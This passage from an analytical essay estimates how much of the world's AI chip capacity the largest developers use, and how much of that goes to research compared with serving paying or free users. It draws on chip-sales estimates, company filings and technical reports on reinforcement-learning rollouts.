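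The argument from paying customers is about harm, so consequential decisions would be the natural unit for testing it. Until developers publish counts of these decisions, an analyst can use compute for the main estimate and report staff use on a separate line. In the example, staff and their agents used 5 per cent of the compute but took 40 per cent of the consequential actions.

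## Starting from the world's stock of AI chips

An analyst measuring compute can start from the total capacity of the world's AI chips and subtract what the largest developers use. The remainder is an upper limit on the compute that other organisations, including governments and companies that host their own models, can be using in data centres.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. It derives such totals mainly from chip makers' revenue, chip prices and shipment figures. Estimating what each developer uses is harder, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have.

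### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

OpenAI is the easiest case because it has published the electrical power of its computing fleet: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert the last figure into a number of chips.

OpenAI's figure of 1.9 GW could cover only the power used by computing equipment, known as IT power, or it could also include cooling and the rest of the building. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent chance that OpenAI meant IT power. If OpenAI meant the whole building, IT power is lower by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7. After small allowances for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's figure, the median estimate of IT power is 1.95 GW.

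How much computing that power can support depends on the mix of chips, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and that OpenAI kept its older chips because it rents on long contracts. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. A megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has roughly three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells, which averages 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, 1,900 megawatts would power about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

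The mix depends on the deployment lag, the time between Nvidia recording a sale and the chip going into use. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of one quarter. Nvidia began selling Blackwells only around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means fewer of them were running by December 2025. The same 1.9 GW then represents less computing.

The full model also includes some older A100 chips. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The median result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and 90 per cent of results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

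Epoch AI checks this against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2024. Because OpenAI's stock of chips was growing, Epoch has to estimate the company's spending rate at the end of December, then divide it by the hourly price of running a chip. At $2 an hour, for example, renting a million H100-equivalents around the clock costs $17.5 billion a year. This method gives an estimate of 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

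The two medians differ by 6 per cent, although one method starts from watts and the other from dollars. But the same methods give 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024, so the close match in 2025 may be partly luck. Both methods probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as a quarter to the estimates.

### The five largest developers

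Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers as of December 2025. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, was formerly called xAI.

| Developer | Median (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power figures from OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
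| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The capacity of its two main data centres |
| **Sum of medians** | **6.1** | | |

The estimates cover research, training and serving together. If the five errors are independent, the total probably lies between about 5 and 7.5 million.

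The figure for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had a motive to make its rival look small, but the spending reports suggest an even smaller fleet, since Anthropic spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added much of its capacity late in the year. A campus in Indiana that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic is also physical evidence of a large fleet, as it held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

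### Why Google and Meta are the weak points

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs make up 42 per cent of the total and have the widest intervals. Both belong to companies that buy chips for many purposes. Google uses its chips to develop and run Gemini, to choose advertisements and to rent computing to other companies. Meta uses its chips for its AI lab and for the recommender systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Even an outsider who knows how many chips either company has bought doesn't know how many go to each use.

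For Google, Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents owned and estimates that 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, though it isn't clear whether she meant half the power, the money or the computing capacity. The cloud half includes businesses' use of Gemini, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's, as well as chips that Google rents out. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half:

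0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That gives DeepMind about 1.6 million. If the two guesses were 20 and 40 per cent, it would have about 1 million, and if they were 60 and 80 per cent, about 2.4 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training alone at roughly 40 per cent of all Google's compute. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because adding the compute that serves Gemini to consumers would leave little or no compute for Google's other internal uses.

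For Meta, the calculation starts with the 2.3 million H100-equivalents it owned, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI allocates roughly half to Meta's AI lab, with a "pretty rough" range of a third to four-fifths, and adds a small amount of rented compute. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but it then went on a hiring spree and promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

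These guesses directly affect *u*. If Google moves a chip from choosing advertisements to training Gemini, that chip's work no longer has an outside user, but Google's purchase records stay the same. Even a perfect division between Meta's lab and its advertising business wouldn't be enough, because Meta also trains its recommenders on thousands of chips, and that training belongs in the narrow count.

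### The share of the world's chips

The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 include chips that were still in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch AI uses the sales total from one or two quarters earlier to estimate how many were running.

| World total at the end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Five developers' share | Remainder (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
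| All chips sold | 20 | 31% | 13.9 |
| Running, with a one-quarter lag | 16 | 38% | 9.9 |
| Running, with a two-quarter lag | 12 | 51% | 5.9 |

The 31 per cent is too low as a share of computing in use, because it compares chips that were running with a total that includes idle ones. The 51 per cent is probably too high. The estimates for Google and Meta already allow for a typical lag of about one quarter, so a lag of two quarters would lower both estimates too. That would cut the five developers' total by nearly half a million and their share to about 47 per cent.

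A delay of one quarter is the best-supported assumption. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, although it had cut this to weeks by late 2025. But some chips go to server assemblers before they reach a cloud company, which adds to the delay.

The estimate of the world total is also subject to error. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents, 5 per cent of the total, because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice (*Changelog*, 2026). It separately raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36 per cent, according to the *Changelog* for its sales data. The five developers' share is therefore uncertain by several percentage points even if the lag is right.

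### What the remainder may hold

With a one-quarter lag, about 9.9 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five developers. Epoch AI doesn't fully break these down, but its other estimates give some idea of what they include.

Google and Meta account for up to 2.7 million chips, which they use mainly for advertising, recommendations and cloud rental. The true figure is lower because Anthropic's total already includes some of these chips, which it rents from Google. Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models may use about 400,000 more. Other cloud customers rent chips for work such as generating video, modelling proteins or training robots.

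The remainder also includes smaller developers and all Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the compute sold since 2022 at about 10 per cent, including domestically made chips. Some of that capacity serves people who can complain or leave, such as users of ByteDance's Doubao app. Separately, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and the buyers have good reason not to disclose what they run on those chips.

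Self-hosted open-weight models and government work make up only part of the remainder, alongside all these other uses. If both ran entirely on data-centre chips outside the five developers' fleets, they could together use at most 62 per cent of the chips running worldwide. The subtraction would give the same result whether their true share was 2 per cent or 20 per cent. Adding the whole remainder to the broad count would treat Instagram's recommendations and Doubao's answers as work that no customer can influence.

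Nvidia attributed 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership. This is a marketing term for projects that build up a country's AI capacity. Governments usually promote these projects, while companies own the chips and may rent them to anyone, so the figure is not a good measure of the government share. If a French start-up trained a model on such a system, the chips would count towards the 15 per cent even if no ministry was involved.

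Ownership figures don't show who uses the chips either. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *AI Chip Owners* divides these companies' chip use into cloud rental, their own AI labs, and products such as search and recommendations, and describes the ranking of the three as "quite unclear". Chips can also be rented more than once. Microsoft, for example, rents some from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers.

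The ceiling doesn't cover two kinds of use, which an analyst has to estimate separately. If a ministry buys access directly from OpenAI, the work may run on chips already counted in OpenAI's 1.74 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers dedicated AI chips from five large designers, so a law office that runs an open-weight model on a gaming computer uses hardware that isn't in the 20 million.

### Changes since the end of 2025

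Epoch AI's estimates of chip users, published in September 2026, are for December 2025. Dividing them by a late-2026 world total would make the developers' share look much too small, because the world's stock of chips has grown so much since then. In newer sales data, Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is twice as many as in the second quarter and more than DeepMind's entire estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

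Developers have also begun renting chips from one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips now belong in Anthropic's row of the table instead of SpaceXAI's. The total for the five developers is unchanged, but adding the chips to Anthropic's row without subtracting them from SpaceXAI's would count them twice.

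The H100-equivalent is also becoming a poorer guide to how much work chips can do. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Two fleets with the same H100-equivalent total may differ a lot in how many agents they can run.

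## Reading the split from developers' accounts

A developer's accounts can give some idea of how much of its compute serves customers, because they usually list the cost of serving customers separately. Even a perfect count of the developer's chips wouldn't show this split. Anthropic published its accounts when it applied to list its shares, and OpenAI's have leaked.

### The subtraction

An income statement starts with revenue and lists costs by purpose. Cost of revenue is the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI developer is mostly inference. Research and development covers training, experiments and researchers' pay. Sales and marketing covers advertising and commissions, and general and administrative covers costs such as lawyers and accountants. Compute can appear in any of these costs, so the analyst also needs the developer's total compute bill.

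research share = (total compute − compute for paying customers − compute for free users) ÷ total compute

If a developer spends $100 million on compute, of which $30 million serves paying customers and $10 million serves free users, its research share is 60 per cent. The analyst subtracts the spending on both groups because both can give feedback. The result is the narrow count for one developer, measured in dollars of compute. This method can't give the broad count, because a ministry's fees go into the same revenue line as everyone else's.

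### Anthropic's first half of 2026

The best public data come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates the split from that filing. The first three rows below are Anthropic's figures, and the next two are Tom's Hardware's estimates.

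| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filing |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimate |
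| **Research share, at least** | **51%** | **66%** | Calculated from the rows above |

Anthropic therefore spent at least two-thirds of its compute money on work with no outside user, up from at least half a year earlier.

Tom's Hardware doesn't explain how it set its limit on free access. Its figure for 2025 is almost the same as Anthropic's sales and marketing line for that period, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives as $120 million, so it may have assumed that free access could fill the entire line. For 2026 the limit looks generous. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) puts the sales and marketing line at $3.17 billion and attributes $2.7 billion of the increase to fees for cloud companies that resell Claude. That leaves less than $0.5 billion for everything else, including advertisements. If Anthropic books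 free access in this line, its research share was at least 68 per cent. The share would rise only to 73 per cent if free access cost nothing, so this uncertainty doesn't matter much.

Two smaller errors affect the research share in opposite directions. Cost of revenue usually includes some customer support and payment fees, so subtracting all of it removes more than compute and makes the share too low. "Infrastructure" may include ordinary data storage and office systems, which would make the share too high.

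Research could be counted as a cost of serving customers, because models go out of date so quickly. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. Most of that revenue would soon disappear without constant research. As an illustration, OnlyCFO moves half of the research line into the cost of serving customers, which cuts the gross margin for the first half from 85 to 55.5 per cent. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic is as profitable as its gross margin suggests. The rapid turnover of models also means that customers judge the results of research within months, but they judge only the finished model, so research compute stays in the narrow count.

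### Revenue per compute dollar

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. But the share of the compute bill that went to serving paying customers fell between the two half-years, from at most 44 per cent to at most 27 per cent, so a shift of chips from research to customers does not explain the rise.

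The ratio compares revenue with all compute, including research. Anthropic explains that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill didn't follow demand during the period. When demand surged, revenue grew much faster than the bill. Revenue divided by cost of revenue is a better measure of what happened to serving. Revenue per dollar of serving cost rose from $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to $6.84 a year later. Part of this increase probably came from more efficient models and from customers willing to pay more for better ones.

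Revenue per dollar of compute fell again in the third quarter, according to figures Anthropic added in an amendment on 2 November. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives $18.81 billion of compute for the first nine months, so the third quarter accounts for about $9.86 billion, more than the first half. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts third-quarter compute at 58 per cent of revenue, or about $1.72 of revenue per compute dollar.

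The main reason for Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments. The company says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

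These totals don't show how the research share changed, because that also depends on the quarter's cost of revenue. If serving customers took the same fraction of revenue as in the first half, and free access the same fraction of compute, the research share was about 68 per cent. If Anthropic rented all the short-term compute to serve customers, the research share was below half. An analyst can choose between these cases by putting the cost of revenue from the amended filing into the formula. The interim figures are unaudited, and Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 10 November, so it's best to take every figure from the latest version.

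### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's 2024 split comes from documents that the company showed investors in September of that year and that journalists later described. The documents put training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research compute at $1 billion. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so its actual research spending in 2024 was higher. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the figure, which brings research and training together to $5 billion, or 74 per cent of the total. Without the doubling, the share would be 69 per cent.

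The documents included a forecast for the last quarter, so the final figures could differ. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's audited accounts give a cost of revenue of $2.65 billion for the year. If all of that was inference, the research share falls to 65 per cent. But OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly about 20 per cent, and normal accounting rules would include this payment in cost of revenue. Subtracting 20 per cent of OpenAI's $3.7 billion in revenue from the cost of revenue leaves $1.9 billion, close to the inference figure that investors saw. The match supports Epoch AI's estimate of a research share of roughly three-quarters, though neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has confirmed the 20 per cent.

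### OpenAI in 2025

Zitron's figures for 2025 come from the same leaked accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified. They show how much of each cost went to Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main supplier of compute at the time.

| Cost in 2025 | Total | Paid to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
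| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |

Microsoft sells OpenAI mainly computing, so the right-hand column is a better guide to compute than the totals, which include salaries. Zitron believes the $10.59 billion is most likely the cost of training models. It probably also covers experiments, since OpenAI books it under research.

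Press reports suggest a different split. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) cite reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, including $4.5 billion for paying users, and infer that free users cost about $4 billion. OpenAI's cloud bill for the year was reportedly $16.3 billion. If about $8.5 billion of that went to inference, then inference made up about half the bill.

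The table below combines these figures in four ways.

| Basis of the estimate | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cloud bill minus reported inference | $7.8 billion | $8.5 billion | 48% |
| Microsoft's research bill, with reported inference | $10.6 billion | $8.5 billion | 55% |
| Microsoft's bills for research, serving and marketing | $10.6 billion | $6.6 billion | 62% |
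| The same bills without a 20% revenue share | $10.6 billion | $4.0 billion | 73% |

Microsoft's bills to OpenAI come to $17.2 billion, which is more than OpenAI's whole reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, even though OpenAI had other suppliers. A revenue share could explain part of the disagreement. At 20 per cent, it would be about $2.6 billion. If Microsoft's bills include it, only $14.6 billion was for compute, which leaves $1.7 billion of the reported cloud bill for other suppliers.

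The same assumption also fits the cost of revenue. Inference for paying users and the revenue share add up to $7.1 billion, close to the $7.5 billion in the accounts. Inference for free users must then be in another line, most likely sales and marketing, which is large enough to include it.

But the research figures still don't match. The press reports leave $7.8 billion for research, whereas OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.59 billion under that heading. For both to be right, about $2.8 billion of the research bill would have to be for something else, such as inference for users, and Zitron reports no sign of that. Microsoft also billed only $0.53 billion to sales and marketing, so if OpenAI records the cost of free users there, it must have bought most of their $4 billion of inference from other suppliers. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI's total cloud bill of $16.3 billion leaves less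 than $2 billion for them.

The reported cloud bill is probably too low. Sevilla and colleagues assume elsewhere in their analysis that inference was 40 per cent of OpenAI's compute. If $8.5 billion was 40 per cent, the total was about $21 billion, which would leave enough for the Microsoft research bill and $2 billion of research compute from other suppliers. Audited accounts also deserve more weight than press reports. The even split is therefore the least convincing of the four results, and 73 per cent is probably too high because it leaves out users whom OpenAI served on other companies' machines. A research share of about 60 per cent, give or take 10 points, fits the evidence best.

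### How the bookkeeping can mislead

An analyst who has no total compute bill and compares the research line with cost of revenue instead will overestimate the research share, because the research line includes salaries and shares for staff. OnlyCFO's illustration implies that Anthropic's research line was about $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Comparing that with its cost of revenue gives a research share of 80 per cent, against the 66 to 73 per cent calculated from compute. At least $3 billion of the line wasn't compute. OpenAI's research line has the same problem. Sevilla and colleagues report that the company awarded $6 billion in shares to its employees in 2025, and many of those employees were researchers.

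An analyst who looks for free users only in cost of revenue will make an error in the same direction. Sevilla and colleagues concluded from a mismatch between two reports that OpenAI books the cost of serving these users under marketing. OpenAI had reportedly spent $300 million on sales and marketing in 2024, but a later report said it spent $2 billion in the first half of 2025, nearly double the total for 2024. The most natural explanation is that the later figures include the cost of running ChatGPT for people who don't pay. Leaving these users out would raise the second estimate in the table from 55 to 70 per cent.

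Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the two developers account for these sales differently. Epoch AI says that Anthropic pays for the computing, counts all the revenue as its own and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20 per cent share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and didn't pay for the computing. OpenAI's compute costs for that period therefore exclude the computing used to serve Microsoft's customers. If that computing equalled a quarter of OpenAI's own, which is Epoch AI's high estimate, including it would lower a research share of 60 per cent to 48 per cent.

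This difference matters even more for Anthropic in 2026, because cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its first-half revenue, according to Hindustan Times. If 48 per cent of its cost of revenue went on serving those customers, and Anthropic had left that cost to the cloud companies, as OpenAI did, its research share would have been at least 76 per cent instead of 66, with no change in how the chips were used. Comparing the two developers' shares without correcting for this makes OpenAI look more focused on research than it is.

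OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their deal in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer gets any share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for customers. OpenAI therefore loses no fee if one of those customers leaves. This use is now a borderline case, like third-party hosting of open-weight models, and an analyst should list it separately.

Even in a complete compute bill, the split between customers and research depends on how the developer allocates the cost of shared chips. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but doesn't disclose how it decides the split. For example, customers might need 60 of a company's 100 chips during the day and 20 at night, while researchers use the rest. If the company divides the cost by hours of use, customers account for 40 per cent. If it charges customers for all the chips it must keep ready for the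 daytime peak, they account for 60 per cent. Either rule is reasonable, and switching between them would change the research share by 20 percentage points even if the work stayed the same.

Shares of spending can also differ from shares of chip-hours, because some compute costs more. The $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter was half of its compute bill. If that compute cost twice as much per chip-hour as the rest, it provided only a third of the chip-hours. When a developer rents expensive chips at short notice to keep up with customer demand, its spending will therefore overstate the share of its compute that serves customers.

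Finally, a developer may serve fewer requests than its customers want to make. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors, "We have consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Anthropic adds that customer demand exceeds the compute available. Tom's Hardware points out that this shortage, as well as better efficiency, kept serving costs down. With more chips, Anthropic might have served many more customers and had a lower research share.

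The shortage doesn't make the measured share wrong, since customers who went without compute didn't use any. But it weakens the argument from paying customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least two-thirds of its compute budget on its own work when it could have sold more to customers. A developer with unmet demand can also replace a customer who leaves, so the threat of leaving matters less than it would if chips were idle.

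### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

The same subtraction doesn't work for the other three large developers, because their parent companies' accounts also cover other businesses. Alphabet's cost of revenue includes Search, YouTube and Google Cloud as well as Gemini, and Meta's comes mostly from running its social networks. An analyst would need a compute bill for the AI lab alone, and would then have to separate what the lab spends on research from what it spends on services.

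The one clue for Google comes from combining two estimates. SemiAnalysis puts DeepMind's training at 40 per cent of Google's compute, and Epoch AI puts all of DeepMind's work at 46 per cent. Together, these would imply that research uses almost 90 per cent of DeepMind's compute, but the two estimates conflict, so the result isn't reliable. Epoch AI is also unsure how much of DeepMind's research supports Google's older products rather than Gemini. There is no comparable figure for Meta's lab.

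SpaceXAI's deals with Anthropic complicate its position. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic may pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. For SpaceXAI, these payments are revenue, and providing the chips is a cost of serving a customer. But Anthropic can use those chips to train its next model, and that work belongs in the narrow count.

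The same is true of every company that rents chips to developers. The $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research in 2025 was, for Microsoft, a sale to a customer. Treating a cloud company's cost of revenue as serving compute would therefore count much of the world's AI training as work for customers. An analyst has to take the split from the accounts of the developer that uses the chips, and can only assume a wide range for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

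## Finding the inference hidden inside training and research

By the estimates above, OpenAI and Anthropic use more than half of their compute for research. During much of this research, the chips are running inference, the same process that answers a customer's question, rather than processing a fixed body of text. Models attempt exercises, generate text to train later models, grade other models' output and take tests.

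### What research compute pays for

Most research compute doesn't go to the training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
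| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Here, a final run includes pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

The spending figures for the Chinese companies come from documents they published before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To find the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu estimated how many arithmetic operations each released model took to train. They divided this by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They matched each period's spending with models released about a quarter later, because developers pay for the compute months before a release.

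For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the number of operations. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, running 60,000 chips for 120 days would cost about $350 million, most of the roughly $500 million Epoch estimates for all of OpenAI's final training runs.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent. Z.ai's spending total leaves out machines the company owns, so its share may be too high. None of these errors seems large enough to mean that final runs made up most of the spending.

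Denain and Wu say the rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that the companies never released. They don't divide the money among these uses, and the companies haven't published a breakdown. Small projects with complete records give some idea of how much compute exploration takes. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text, records 16,044 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Producing the final body of text took 6,145 of them, and exploratory work took the rest. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), failed attempts added 775 GPU-hours to a training stage whose successful runs took 1,697.

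### Reinforcement learning as inference

Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, teaches a model by trial and error. One round has four steps.

1. The developer picks a batch of prompts, which are tasks such as a maths problem or a bug to fix.
2. The model makes several separate attempts, or rollouts, at each task.
3. A program or another model scores every rollout, for example by running tests on the repaired code.
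4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely, and the adjusted model starts the next round.

The second step is inference, and the third is too if a model does the scoring. The number of tokens the model writes is:

tokens generated = prompts × rollouts per prompt × tokens per rollout

A round with 512 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt has 4,096 rollouts. The AI developer Reflection used batches of this size in a late stage of training its Beam model, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, one round would generate about 41 million tokens.

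The prompts in the formula have to include those the developer later discards. If every rollout for a prompt succeeds, or every one fails, the model has no difference to learn from. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on open-weight models, therefore removes such groups of rollouts before the update. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) counts the discarded groups in its token budget.

The formula also leaves out the model's input tokens. An agent that fixes software processes its growing record of the task again at every turn. Beam could reuse stored results for over 94 per cent of its input, but for much of the run it still processed more new input tokens than it generated as output.

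Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about 6, because the software also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses the same rule and adds a term that grows with the length of the text. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion for each token.

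If a model trains once on every token it generates, generation takes 2 of every 8 operations, or 25 per cent.

### From operations to chip time

Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of operations because it uses chips inefficiently. To write each token, a chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. Training uses chips more efficiently because it processes many tokens for each fetch.

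Uneven rollout lengths waste more time. *EfficientRollout* (2026) explains that a few long answers can keep a batch running after most of the others have finished. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the first chip to finish its share of a batch sat idle for about 76 per cent of the generation phase.

Suppose chips reach 10 per cent of their rated speed during generation and 40 per cent during training. Both figures are assumptions. The relative chip time is then:

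generation: 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20

training: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

generation's share: 20 ÷ (20 + 15) = 57%

The result depends only on the ratio between the two utilisation figures. Generation takes 25 per cent of the chip time again if they are equal, and more than half if training utilisation is more than three times generation utilisation.

| Utilisation in generation | Utilisation in training | Generation's share of chip time |
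|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 31% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 40% | 57% |
| 3% | 40% | 82% |

Published measurements cover most of this range. In pretraining, the two Olmo 3 models reached 41 and 43 per cent, close to the assumption, but Beam reached only 21 per cent when running steadily and 18 per cent on average. For generation, *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured 3 to 10 per cent for audio models on an H100. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports "well below 10%" for post-training as a whole. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a study of how to plan inference capacity, gives the highest figures for generation. It assumes 30 per cent on an H100 and 18 per cent on the older A100, based on published benchmarks, so its figures may not fit long, uneven rollouts.

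Denain and Wu give ranges for reinforcement learning of 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. So 10 per cent is a reasonable assumption for generation, though it may be too high for agents doing long tasks.

### What developers and researchers have measured

Some technical reports make such assumptions unnecessary by publishing how much time or how many chips went to rollouts. *Miles v0.1* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) each describe a system that dedicates separate chips to generation and training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports timings for a 32-billion-parameter model on tasks whose lengths matched real customer traffic. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a figure for answers of up to 16,000 tokens.

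| Source | What the share measures | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Time per round | 49–58% |
| *Miles v0.1* | Chips assigned | 50% |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | Chips assigned | 67% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Time per round | Nearly 70% |
| *SortedRL* | Computing resources | Up to 70% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Chips assigned | 80–84% |
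| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Time per round, main stage | 81–87% |
| *Olmo 3* | Compute used | 83% (32B model), 93% (7B model) |
| *History Rhymes* | Time, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84–91% |

The worked example's 57 per cent is near the bottom of the table. Several of these papers propose ways to speed up rollouts, so their researchers had reason to choose workloads in which rollouts were slow. But the reports on Beam, CantoneseLLM and Olmo describe models built for use, and their shares are among the highest. Longer answers raise the share further. In *History Rhymes*, it passed 95 per cent when answers could be 32,000 tokens or longer.

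These are shares of reinforcement learning alone. Generation's share of a whole training run also depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer does. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 chip-days. It then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for around four weeks. If all of those chips were in use throughout, reinforcement learning took 294,000 chip-days, of which 234,000 to 248,000 went to generation. Generation would then have taken 55 to 58 per cent of the two stages' combined chip time.

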